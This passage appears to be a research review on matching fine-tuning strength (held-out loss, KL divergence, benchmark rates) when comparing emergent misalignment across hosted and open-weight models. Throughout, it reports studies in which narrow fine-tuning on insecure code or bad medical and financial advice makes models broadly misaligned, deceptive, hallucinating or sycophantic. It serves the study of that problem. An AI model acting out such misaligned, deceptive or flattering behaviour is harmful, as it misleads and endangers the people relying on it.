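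Even an error of 0.03 can hide a large difference in training strength, because loss changes little near the best learning rate. Averaging over more steps reduces the noise, but in a 40-step run, the last 25 steps include much of the period when the loss was still falling. *BLOCK-EM* reports its final losses as an exponential moving average, which gives recent steps more weight but still includes earlier ones.

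Using the same validation file for both runs solves most of this problem, because an unusually easy or hard set of examples then affects both in much the same way.

### Evidence that loss tracks misalignment

The most direct evidence comes from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its coding version and Microsoft's Phi-4 with LoRA, computing the loss only on the replies. The datasets were insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice, bad car-maintenance advice and two sets of real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. One chemistry set used the most upvoted answers and the other used the most downvoted. Both caused some misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more.

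In most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the loss. The pattern was less clear when the loss levelled off early, as it did for Phi-4 on financial advice.

They tried 29 learning-rate schedules on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, looking for one that taught the financial advice with less misalignment. Some schedules used cosine decay, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered the rate in cycles. For each pair of runs in which the lower-loss run was also better aligned, they calculated the difference in alignment score, on a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives the largest such difference and the correlation between loss and alignment score. A positive correlation means that runs with higher loss tended to be better aligned.

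| Test questions | Correlation | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 24 from the original insecure-code study | 0.83 | 16.1 |
| 320 about harmful behaviour | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| 200 general user questions | 0.51 | 4.1 |

The 16-point difference is probably noise. The 24 questions are eight questions in three formats, and when Zhang and colleagues used only 24 of the 320 harmfulness questions, the largest difference rose from 1.5 to 14.4 points. The 29 runs also form 406 possible pairs, so one pair could easily differ a lot by chance. The small differences on the larger question sets are therefore more convincing.

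Still, the test covered one model, one dataset and only LoRA training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the schedules may not have produced meaningfully different models, since the cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had very similar loss curves and the cosine runs ended at similar losses. They also found that misalignment fluctuated more at low losses, where researchers would usually compare finished runs.

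The correlations may also partly reflect the learning rate. The runs included rates of 1e-5 and 3e-5, and a higher rate could separately lower the loss and increase misalignment. This wouldn't matter much for matching two runs of the same model, since loss would still indicate how strongly each was trained. But a correlation produced this way gives no reason to expect another model with the same loss to be equally misaligned.

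A related result does extend across models, but it uses behaviour instead of loss. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or excessively flattering answers. They varied the learning rate, batch size, epochs, weight decay, LoRA rank and amount of data. For each run, they measured how often the model showed the trained behaviour in the training domain (such as medical advice) and in other domains (such as home repairs). The two rates were closely related:

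Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a standard normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. When training could change all layers, one line fitted all five models well for each pair of domains (R² of at least 0.9 in the 14 main comparisons). Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs mostly moved a model along this line. Training strength therefore largely determined both rates, and how well a model had learned the narrow behaviour predicted how far that behaviour had spread.

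The line was less accurate for a model that hadn't been used to fit it, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe answers. In one comparison, OLMo-3-7B was an outlier, with a slope of 0.16 when the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. Loss could work similarly across models, but Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test it, and loss also reflects things other than the harmful behaviour.

### Equal loss with different behaviour

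Two models can have nearly the same loss on the training task and differ greatly outside it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned eight models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Their losses ranged from 0.509 to 0.537 on the kinds of experiments used in training, and from 0.788 to 1.033 on 18 new experiments, a range almost nine times as wide. After fine-tuning, larger models kept most of their initial advantage on the new experiments but almost none on the training task. These results concern prediction rather than harmful behaviour.

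Models of the same size and design can fit a fine-tuning task equally well but generalise differently. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and data order, then fine-tuned them all on the same task. Models that never generalised beyond the training distribution fitted the task as well as models that did.

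This may be partly because loss combines several kinds of learning. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer into the parts that come from answering in the expected form, choosing the right option and spelling it out. Across 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first part, which doesn't count toward accuracy. Similarly, a model trained on insecure code can lower its loss by learning the layout and naming habits of the replies, which needn't make it misaligned.

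A researcher could estimate how much of the fall in loss comes from such habits by training a control model on secure code and using insecure replies as its validation file. If the control's loss on the insecure replies falls by 0.08 and the insecure model's falls by 0.11, most of the insecure model's fall has little to do with security flaws. Two runs with the same total fall could differ greatly in how much is left after subtracting the control's fall.

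Misbehaviour can also keep growing after the loss has levelled off. With Adam, the weights can keep moving even when the loss has almost stopped falling, unless the learning rate has decayed. The late onset of misalignment in the insecure-code runs of *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is consistent with this, and the medical runs show something similar for truthfulness. Loss progress had already reached 100% by step 32 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and step 40 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but neither model showed a significant drop in TruthfulQA accuracy at that step. Both were significantly less truthful by the end of training. The effect may already have been growing without reaching significance, but the later change was not visible in the loss.

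An extreme form of this is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to solve new ones. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, notes that training loss and accuracy give no advance warning of the change. Grokking is only an analogy for fine-tuning, because the classic examples are small networks learning modular arithmetic.

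Changing the training method can separate loss from misalignment even more clearly. One *BLOCK-EM* experiment combined a penalty on internal features with freezing all later layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on bad financial advice, the model showed 3% misalignment instead of 38%, and its loss on the advice was no worse.

### A narrow and a general solution to the same task

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, trained models that learned a harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. The team called this the general solution and wanted a narrow one, in which the model gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally.

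Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't work. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When that share was low enough to remove all general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Adding a second term to the training objective did work. The team wrote good and bad advice in other fields, and the new term penalised the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model on those examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The team trained narrow and general versions in three ways, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model: a rank-32 LoRA adapter, a rank-1 adapter, and a single trained vector added to the layer's activations.

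They then compared the two solutions on three tests:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled the trained parameters up and down and measured the training loss at each size. The narrow solution usually needed larger parameters to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.
- **Stability.** They replaced part of each trained matrix or vector x with random noise y at right angles to it, using x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy, which keeps the overall size about the same if x and y are equally large. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
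- **Continued training.** They removed the KL penalty and kept training the narrow solution. It turned into the general solution, and the model became broadly misaligned.

The general solution had the lower loss in all three setups, so the finished models weren't matched on loss. But a run that ends at the general solution starts at the original model's loss and finishes below the narrow solution's, so it must pass through the narrow solution's loss. Two models with that loss could therefore be a fully trained narrow model and a partly trained general one. The general model's degree of misalignment at that point is unknown, but training is already moving it towards broad misalignment, while the narrow model gives no misaligned answers to the general questions.

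This is less of a problem for most reproductions than it first appears. Ordinary training, without a KL penalty, leads to the general solution, and the narrow solution doesn't last once the penalty is removed. If a hosted and an open model both use ordinary training on the same few thousand examples, they will probably both move towards the general solution. Zhang and colleagues found no better-aligned run at the same loss, which is consistent with this.

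Soligo and colleagues also got narrow misalignment without a penalty by training for many epochs on very few examples, about 4 for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for rank 32. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some answered entirely in Mandarin. Because they had seen the same few examples so many times, their training loss was presumably very low, so matching on it would have been especially misleading.

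The choice of layers also affects how far misalignment spreads. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers on bad medical advice, unsafe answers spread less to home-repair questions than when they trained only the first three (slopes of 0.37 and 0.63). Once a model had learned the medical behaviour well, training later layers caused less misalignment elsewhere at the same rate of bad medical advice. OpenAI doesn't disclose which layers it trains, or whether it adds a penalty or safety examples of its own. Any of these could make a hosted model much less misaligned than an open one that has learned the data equally well.

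### What a match on loss can rule out

Suppose training on insecure code misaligns a hosted model but not an open one. If the open model's held-out loss, in bits per byte, fell much less than the hosted model's, weak training is the first explanation to test. If it fell by as much or more, the open model probably did learn the data, and weak training is a less likely explanation. The hosted run may still have continued for longer after its loss levelled off, and comparing the full loss curves would help show whether it did.

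When the models' losses match but their misalignment differs, we can't tell from loss alone whether the models themselves cause the difference. They may have learned different solutions, as happened in Soligo and colleagues' experiments. There, the general solution's KL divergence from the chat model was about twice the narrow solution's, even on medical questions.

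## Can KL divergence from the starting model serve as the common measure?

KL divergence measures how far fine-tuning has moved a model's output probabilities, so it comes closer than training loss to measuring fine-tuning strength. Because it needs no correct answers, researchers can measure it on any prompts, including ones unrelated to the training data. It is easy to estimate for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's service returns too little information to estimate it for whole replies from a hosted model, so researchers have to use partial versions.

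### Two directions

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The result is in nats. It is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order. Suppose the starting model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.7 and 0.3:

KL(fine-tuned‖starting) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154

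KL(starting‖fine-tuned) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116

The two directions differ much more when fine-tuning introduces behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. If the second token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, KL(fine-tuned‖starting) is 0.60 and KL(starting‖fine-tuned) is 0.10. KL(fine-tuned‖starting) therefore gives more weight to new behaviour, such as harmful answers from a model that used to be harmless, and KL(starting‖fine-tuned) gives more weight to behaviour the model has lost. Writing the direction out is safer than calling it "forward" or "reverse", because those labels depend on which model a paper treats as the reference.

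### Per response, per token and per byte

The KL of a whole response is the sum of the KL at each token position, averaged over responses from the model on the left of the ‖ sign. If responses have 200 tokens and the average KL is 0.05 nats per token, the KL is 10 nats per response. A model that writes longer responses will tend to have a higher KL per response even if its KL per token is no higher.

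Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect. Dividing by the number of bytes instead also corrects for different tokenizers, and the conversion is the same as for loss. At 4 bytes per token, 0.05 nats per token is 0.018 bits per byte.

Any average over a long reply can hide an important change at one position. If the first token determines whether the model refuses a request, a change of 2 nats there adds only 0.01 nats to the per-token average of a 200-token reply.

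### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can add up the KL over every possible reply, because there are infinitely many. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to sample replies from model P, score each one under both models, and average ln(P/Q). In the two-token example, each sample from the fine-tuned model gives either −0.25 or 1.10. The long-run average is 0.154, but an estimate from five samples will be negative 17% of the time, because all five will be the first token.

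A common fix, due to John Schulman, adds Q/P − 1 to each sample. The two possible values become 0.03 and 0.43, so the estimate can't be negative, and its average stays the same. But Amini and colleagues show that this estimate's variance can be unbounded. They recommend keeping the sampled replies but calculating the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position. Their method gives the right answer on average, and its variance is never higher than the basic method's. In the two-token example, it gives 0.154 every time.

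With an open-weight model, this better estimate takes almost no extra compute, since scoring a reply already produces the probabilities of every token. If the model was trained with LoRA, switching off the adapter gives the starting model.

### Choosing the prompts

The choice of prompts determines what KL measures. KL on held-out examples of the training task measures how far the model moved in learning the task, while KL on unrelated prompts, such as ordinary user questions, measures spillover, meaning changes outside the training task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) focuses on KL on the new task, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures it on tasks the model should retain.

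A small KL on the training task doesn't guarantee small changes on other tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL on an earlier task limits how much performance on that task can fall, but argues that restricting KL on the current task prevents forgetting only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic news articles cut its score on hard maths problems from 49.9% to 24.5%. With a fairly strong KL penalty, the score still fell to 27.6%.

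When spillover is the result under study, as with emergent misalignment, it makes more sense to match KL on the training task. Suppose a hosted and an open model have the same KL on insecure-code prompts, but on ordinary questions the hosted model's KL is 0.05 nats per token and the open model's is 0.01. The same change on the task then spilled over more in the hosted model, which is a finding about the models. If the researcher had instead trained the open model until it also reached 0.05 on ordinary questions, matching would have removed this difference, which is part of the outcome under study.

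Matching on unrelated prompts can still answer the narrower question of whether one model's spillover is more harmful than the other's when the total amount is equal. The matching prompts should then be different from the ones that test for misalignment.

Two models with equal KL on the training task may have learned it to different degrees, because they may start at different distances from the data. If one model initially writes insecure code 10% of the time and another 50% of the time, and both end at 90%, the KL for that choice alone is 1.76 nats in the first model and 0.37 in the second. Matching their KL would leave the first model undertrained. Comparing held-out losses as well would reveal this.

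### What OpenAI's API returns

Estimating KL by sampling requires scoring the same text under both models, which OpenAI's chat service doesn't allow. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, the service returns log probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated, and the page lists no option to score text the user supplies. The user can therefore see how probable a fine-tuned model's reply was under that model, but not under the starting model.

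At each position, the service can also return up to 20 of the most likely tokens with their log probabilities. If the model samples a token outside its top 20, the service reports that token's log probability as −9999.0. This value only marks the token as very unlikely, so including it in an average would ruin the estimate.

These limits still allow an exact comparison of the top tokens at the start of a reply, where both models have only the same prompt as context. Later positions are comparable only when both models have generated the same text so far. One request can return up to 128 replies, so short or formulaic answers will produce many such matches. These matches overrepresent predictable text, though, and will exclude replies in which the models diverge early.

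Measuring KL divergence requires both the starting model and the fine-tuned one, so it is worth saving the log probabilities from both before OpenAI shuts the models down in January. Services that let users download the fine-tuned weights don't have this problem.

### Workable substitutes

To calculate truncated KL at a position where both models have the same context, the researcher keeps the tokens that appear in both top-20 lists, merges all other tokens into one "other" category, and computes KL over these categories. Merging categories can never increase KL, so the result is less than or equal to the full KL.

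It can be far too low if the change is among the merged tokens. Suppose the service returned only two alternatives:

| Token | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C (not returned) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| D (not returned) | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The true KL(fine-tuned‖starting) is 0.40, but merging C and D gives 0.05. With 20 alternatives, the "other" category is usually much smaller, and its size can be checked by adding up the returned probabilities. If a token is on the fine-tuned model's list but not the starting model's, its probability under the starting model can't exceed that of the starting model's twentieth token, which allows a tighter lower limit on the KL. The researcher should truncate the open model's probabilities in the same way, so both estimates have a similar bias.

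**Answer frequencies.** Researchers can also ask fixed multiple-choice questions and compare how often each model picks each answer. This method ignores wording, works across tokenizers, and is the easiest way to cover topics such as ethics or honesty. The first token's log probabilities often give the frequencies directly. If they don't, researchers can sample many answers and count them.

Estimating KL from answer counts biases it upwards, because two samples differ by chance even if the models are identical. With four options and 128 answers from each model, the expected KL between identical models is about 3/128, or 0.023 nats per question. Comparing two batches of answers from the starting model shows how large this error is in practice. An answer that never appears in one sample would make KL infinite, so it is common to add a small number such as 0.5 to every count. This method also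 can't detect changes that don't affect the choice of answer, and a model that now replies in code may not choose an answer at all.

**The fall in held-out loss.** If the fine-tuned model has learned the distribution of the training data exactly, the fall in its held-out loss equals KL(fine-tuned‖starting) on the same prompts. In the two-token example, learning a 70/30 split exactly would lower the loss by 0.154 nats. But if the data had a 50/50 split and the model had only reached 70/30, the loss would have fallen by 0.424 nats, while the KL would still be 0.154. The fall in loss therefore overstates the KL of a partly trained model. It also doesn't measure the KL on unrelated prompts.

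### Does KL predict side effects?

The best-known evidence concerns forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. They wanted a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of training method.

Their strongest result comes from a small image network, not a language model. They first trained the network to classify pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They then fine-tuned it to answer with any even digit when the pictured digit was even and any odd digit when it was odd, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. The table shows how well a quadratic curve in each quantity explained that drop in accuracy.

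| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(starting‖fine-tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned‖starting) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Size of the weight change, three versions | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two versions | 0.52–0.55 |

One experiment tested whether KL affects forgetting or only correlates with it, by working out which correct labels would require the smallest KL and training the network on those. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that KL matters for forgetting in the image network. The weak results for weight changes are a reason not to use them to measure fine-tuning strength.

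In the language-model experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Here R² was 0.71. They attribute the extra scatter to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, noting that the errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't show that noise is the cause. All these runs used the same language model, so they can't show that two different models with the same KL will forget equally.

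Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, using reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, or supervised fine-tuning on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They estimated KL(starting‖fine-tuned) from 100 examples per run. Across the 18 runs, the correlation between this estimate and the average drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52 (R² = 0.27).

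Reinforcement learning had the smallest KL and the smallest drop in all six combinations of model and task. For matching a hosted run, the comparison between the two supervised methods is more relevant:

| Model and training task | KL, own answers | Drop | KL, Llama-70B answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama, knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 |
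| Llama, arithmetic | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen, instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 |

The run with the larger KL had the larger drop in only two of the six rows. The relationship between KL and the drop also varied by task. Qwen lost 11.9 points at a KL of 9.2 after training on knowledge questions, but only 6.2 points at a KL of 47.8 after training on instructions.

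The correlation may be weak partly because it pools all three tasks, and the arithmetic KL values dominate it. Those values are so large that they are probably sums over whole responses. Using the logarithm of KL raises the correlation for the same 18 runs to about 0.62, which is still too weak to treat equal KL as equal forgetting.

Other tests are also mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one of its datasets and often a negative one on the other, though with only six data points per combination. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is more encouraging. It fine-tuned models of several sizes on school maths problems with many different settings, and both safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL per token grew. It concludes that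 the same range of KL describes the different models until they begin to overfit.

None of these studies tested emergent misalignment. They support using KL to compare runs of one model on one dataset, where it should at least separate weak training from strong training. The evidence that KL values are comparable across different models is much weaker.

### How large is a typical KL?

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measured KL between many pairs of public models by scoring the same 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, under every model. For two similar models, KL is roughly half the variance, across passages, of the difference between their log probabilities, so the method doesn't need samples from either model.

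| Comparison | Median KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same model 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 |
| Same design, different random seed | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (66 pairs) | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit compression | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit compression | 0.49 |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pair of any type | 2.2 |

At 4 bytes per token, 0.40 bits per byte is about 1.1 nats per token. The fine-tuning results vary widely, with a mean of 1.5 bits per byte and a standard deviation of 3.6, so the median isn't a sensible target for a reproduction. The passages also aren't chat prompts, and Kishino and colleagues didn't test how much the results depend on the kind of text.

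The compression results also call for caution, because storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision moved it about as far in KL as a typical fine-tuning run, even though people expect models compressed this way to behave much the same. If an open-weight run stores its frozen weights at 4-bit or 8-bit precision, the researcher should measure KL from a starting model stored the same way. Otherwise the result will include the effect of compression as well as fine-tuning.

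### Equal KL, different changes

Two models can have the same KL divergence from the starting model even if one has changed its style and the other its values. In the two-token example, the KL is 0.154 nats whether the tokens are "Sure" and "Certainly" or the first words of a refusal and of a harmful answer.

Misalignment can rise sharply with only a small KL from the starting model. Suppose a judge sorts every answer into aligned or misaligned. The KL of the full answers is then the KL between the two models' rates of misalignment, plus the KL from differences within each category. If the starting model gives misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, raising the rate to 6% requires a KL of only 0.19 nats per response, and raising it to 20% requires 0.88. Betley and colleagues found about these rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o, respectively. The supervised runs on instruction following in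 *Retaining by Doing* had KLs between 25 and 61. The difference between 6% and 20% misalignment would barely change a total that large.

Format is a particular problem when fine-tuning on insecure code. A model that starts answering ordinary questions with programs will have a very high KL, even if the programs are harmless. If the hosted model still answers in prose and the open model answers in code, matching their KL could leave the open model with far less of the change that matters.

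A secure-code control trained with the same settings helps here, as it does with loss. The researcher measures the KL between the insecure and secure models instead of the KL from the starting model, so habits the two models share, such as replying in code, mostly cancel out. The same comparison also works with truncated KL or answer frequencies on a hosted service.

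## Can behaviour on benchmarks serve as the common measure?

Benchmarks work on a hosted model without access to its weights or probabilities, because measuring behaviour only requires sending prompts. A researcher could match two models on how well they perform the trained task, how much coherence or general ability they have lost, or the behaviour under study, such as the rate of misaligned answers. The trained task is the best of these measures, but many models reach their top score on it long before training ends.

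### Why matching on misalignment is circular

Suppose training on insecure code makes a hosted model give misaligned answers 20% of the time and an open model 6%. The researcher then raises the open model's learning rate until it also reaches 20%. The experiment was meant to find out whether the two models differ after equally strong training, but this procedure makes their rates equal whether they do or not.

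We can interpret the extra training only if we have another measure of strength. If the open model, when its rate was 6%, already wrote insecure code as reliably as the hosted one, it is probably more resistant. If it had barely learned the task by then, its first run was too weak.

Matching on the trained task can also be partly circular. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measures both the trained behaviour and broad misalignment by applying cut-offs to a single alignment score, and notes that anything that shifts the score changes both rates. For insecure code, a researcher can avoid this by checking the code for security flaws instead of having a judge score its alignment.

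Matching models on the outcome is legitimate when the aim is to produce a given behaviour for later study. Soligo and colleagues built their harmful-advice datasets partly to induce misalignment more consistently. Someone testing a misalignment detector might want a hosted and an open model that both misbehave 20% of the time, though comparing the two can't show which is easier to misalign.

The two models may also misbehave in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in 104 fine-tuned models, on a scale from 0 (no change from the starting model) to 1 (the largest possible increase). Among these models, 1,317 pairs had identical misalignment rates on the eight questions from the original insecure-code study. In 68% of these pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, most often deception.

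### Performance on the trained task

Schreiber and Goldstein measure task progress as the share of a run's total fall in code security score that a checkpoint has reached. This measure can't compare finished runs, because every run ends at 100%. It is also unreliable if the starting model could already do the task, because the total fall is then small. If the score falls only from 40 to 36 and each measurement of a checkpoint is uncertain by 2 points, a checkpoint that scores 38 could have reached anywhere from 0% to 100% of the fall.

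Task progress also has a ceiling. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 100% by step 8 of 43, and its misalignment appeared only after that. Task progress therefore can't measure the difference in training between step 8 and step 43, which is what matters here.

A fixed scale makes finished runs comparable. The researcher can report the share of held-out requests that the model answers with insecure code, before and after training. To allow for different starting points, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* divides the change in a rate by the room it had to rise:

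normalised change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from 10% to 55% and one that goes from 50% to 75% both score 0.5, because each closes half the gap to 100%. The formula becomes unstable when the starting rate is close to 100%, and it doesn't remove the ceiling. To avoid the ceiling, the researcher needs weaker runs, with fewer examples or a lower learning rate, in which both models are only partway through learning the task.

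### Coherence and general ability

Scores on general ability benchmarks change too little to be used for matching fine-tuning strength. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, training on insecure code lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points on science questions, 2.6 on school maths and 0.6 on following instructions. The maths test had 200 questions, so a score of 80% would have a standard error of 2.8 points. Two runs of very different strength could easily get the same score.

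Coherence changes more, but the size of the change doesn't track the size of the misalignment shift. The share of coherent answers fell slightly more in Qwen3-8B (26.5 points) than in Ministral-3-14B (23.0 points), yet Ministral's average misalignment shift was more than twice as large as Qwen's (0.565 versus 0.236).

Both measures are more useful as warnings that training was too strong. Most studies count misaligned answers only among coherent ones, so a badly damaged model can produce a misleading rate. If half of 100 answers are incoherent and 10 of the rest are misaligned, the rate is 20% of coherent answers but 10% of all answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* warns that an intervention that destroys fluency leaves few coherent answers, so a misalignment rate that requires coherence falls for reasons unrelated to alignment.

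### A harmless calibration task

Another approach is to measure training strength on a separate, harmless dataset. The researcher trains the hosted model on it with the settings planned for the harmful data, then trains the open model on it at several learning rates and picks the rate at which it learns the harmless task as well as the hosted model did. The researcher then trains each model on the harmful data with its own settings. The matching isn't circular, because it doesn't use the harmful behaviour.

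The dataset could teach a fixed answer format or a set of invented facts. Models learn formats quickly and may already follow them, so scores can reach the maximum. Invented facts are absent from both models' earlier training data, so both models score near zero before fine-tuning. The researcher can then choose the number of facts and repetitions so that the hosted model learns only about half of the facts. The researcher should word the test questions differently from the training examples.

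The method assumes that a setting that trains two models equally hard on one dataset will also do so on another. Each of the following studies tests something close to this assumption, but none tests it directly.

O'Neill and colleagues predicted the best learning rate for each of their four datasets from the other three. The median error was zero, and nine in ten predictions were within a factor of about three. But across their datasets, the best rate rose with the number of tokens per example, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 for LoRA and 1.8 to 2.1 for full fine-tuning, so the calibration replies should be about as long as the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues found that the best learning rates of different LoRA variants kept roughly the same ratios across models and tasks. One variant's best rate was consistently less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's. Both results are encouraging, but they concern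 the best learning rate rather than how much the model changed.

The results in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* are less encouraging. The paper trained eight models with the same settings on 13 datasets. Two of the datasets each directly taught a behaviour that the benchmark measures, either hallucination (making up facts) or sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily). The table shows how much each model learned of these two behaviours, and its average misalignment shift across all 13 datasets.

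| Model | Hallucination learned | Sycophancy learned | Average misalignment shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.995 | 0.675 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.974 | 0.224 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.831 | 0.455 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.479 | 0.832 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.672 | 0.263 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.930 | 0.535 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

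Either dataset would have shown that the last two models learned very little. But the two datasets rank the other six differently (rank correlation −0.2). Llama-3.3-70B learned hallucination almost completely but little sycophancy, and Gemma-3-12B did the reverse. A researcher who calibrated on one dataset would have misjudged the other. The measurements are rough because they rest on 23 hallucination and 71 sycophancy questions, all on subjects the training data didn't cover.

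The table also changes how we should read the benchmark's ranking, because the two models that seem most resistant to misalignment are the two that failed to learn the behaviours they were trained on. The paper suggests that LoRA has less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because the adapter reaches the attention matrices in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Alternatively, these models may resist learning harmful behaviour in particular. A harmless calibration task could help distinguish between these explanations. If Qwen3.8-27B learned invented facts as easily as the other models, weak training would be a poor explanation for its result.

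### How many answers are enough?

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference), the number of answers needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. Distinguishing 5% from 7% takes about 2,200 answers per model, while distinguishing 5% from 20% takes only about 70. Many studies collect a few hundred answers, which is enough to find a large effect but not to compare two small ones.

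*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two harmless datasets, one expressing unpopular aesthetic preferences and the other answering ordinary questions with references to excrement. Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%) after training on the first and in 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on the second. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six.

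To show that two models match, the researcher should choose a tolerance in advance and show that the difference between them falls within it. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because one is rarely detectable in a small sample. If both models perform the trained task about 90% of the time, showing that they agree to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 600 held-out prompts per model.

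These figures are based on the assumption that every answer is independent. A researcher who gets 2,200 answers by asking eight questions 275 times each learns a lot about those questions but little about any others. In Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment, the gap in alignment score between the insecure and secure versions ranged from 2.1 points, on a question about a user who is fed up with her husband, to 32.1 points on "What is your wish?". Two of the eight questions accounted for 60% of the total gap. More answers also can't average out the variation between training runs, so a researcher would need to train with more seeds.

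### Judges and question formats

The measured misalignment rate depends on the judge as well as the model. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 26.9% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned. Averaging over the judge's probabilities for each score gave 32.7% either way. For the aesthetic-preference model, changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.7% to 8.0%.

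*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* had three judges score the same 400 answers from a model trained on risky financial advice. GPT-4o marked 9.9% of the answers it could score as misaligned, GPT-OSS 5.8% and Llama-3.1-8B 0.5%. This was a small audit of one model, but the spread is larger than many differences between hosted and open models. The original GPT-4o judge was no longer available because the service had withdrawn that version. Newer hosted judges may not support probability averaging. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, GPT-5.1 and its successors return at most five token probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra returns none.

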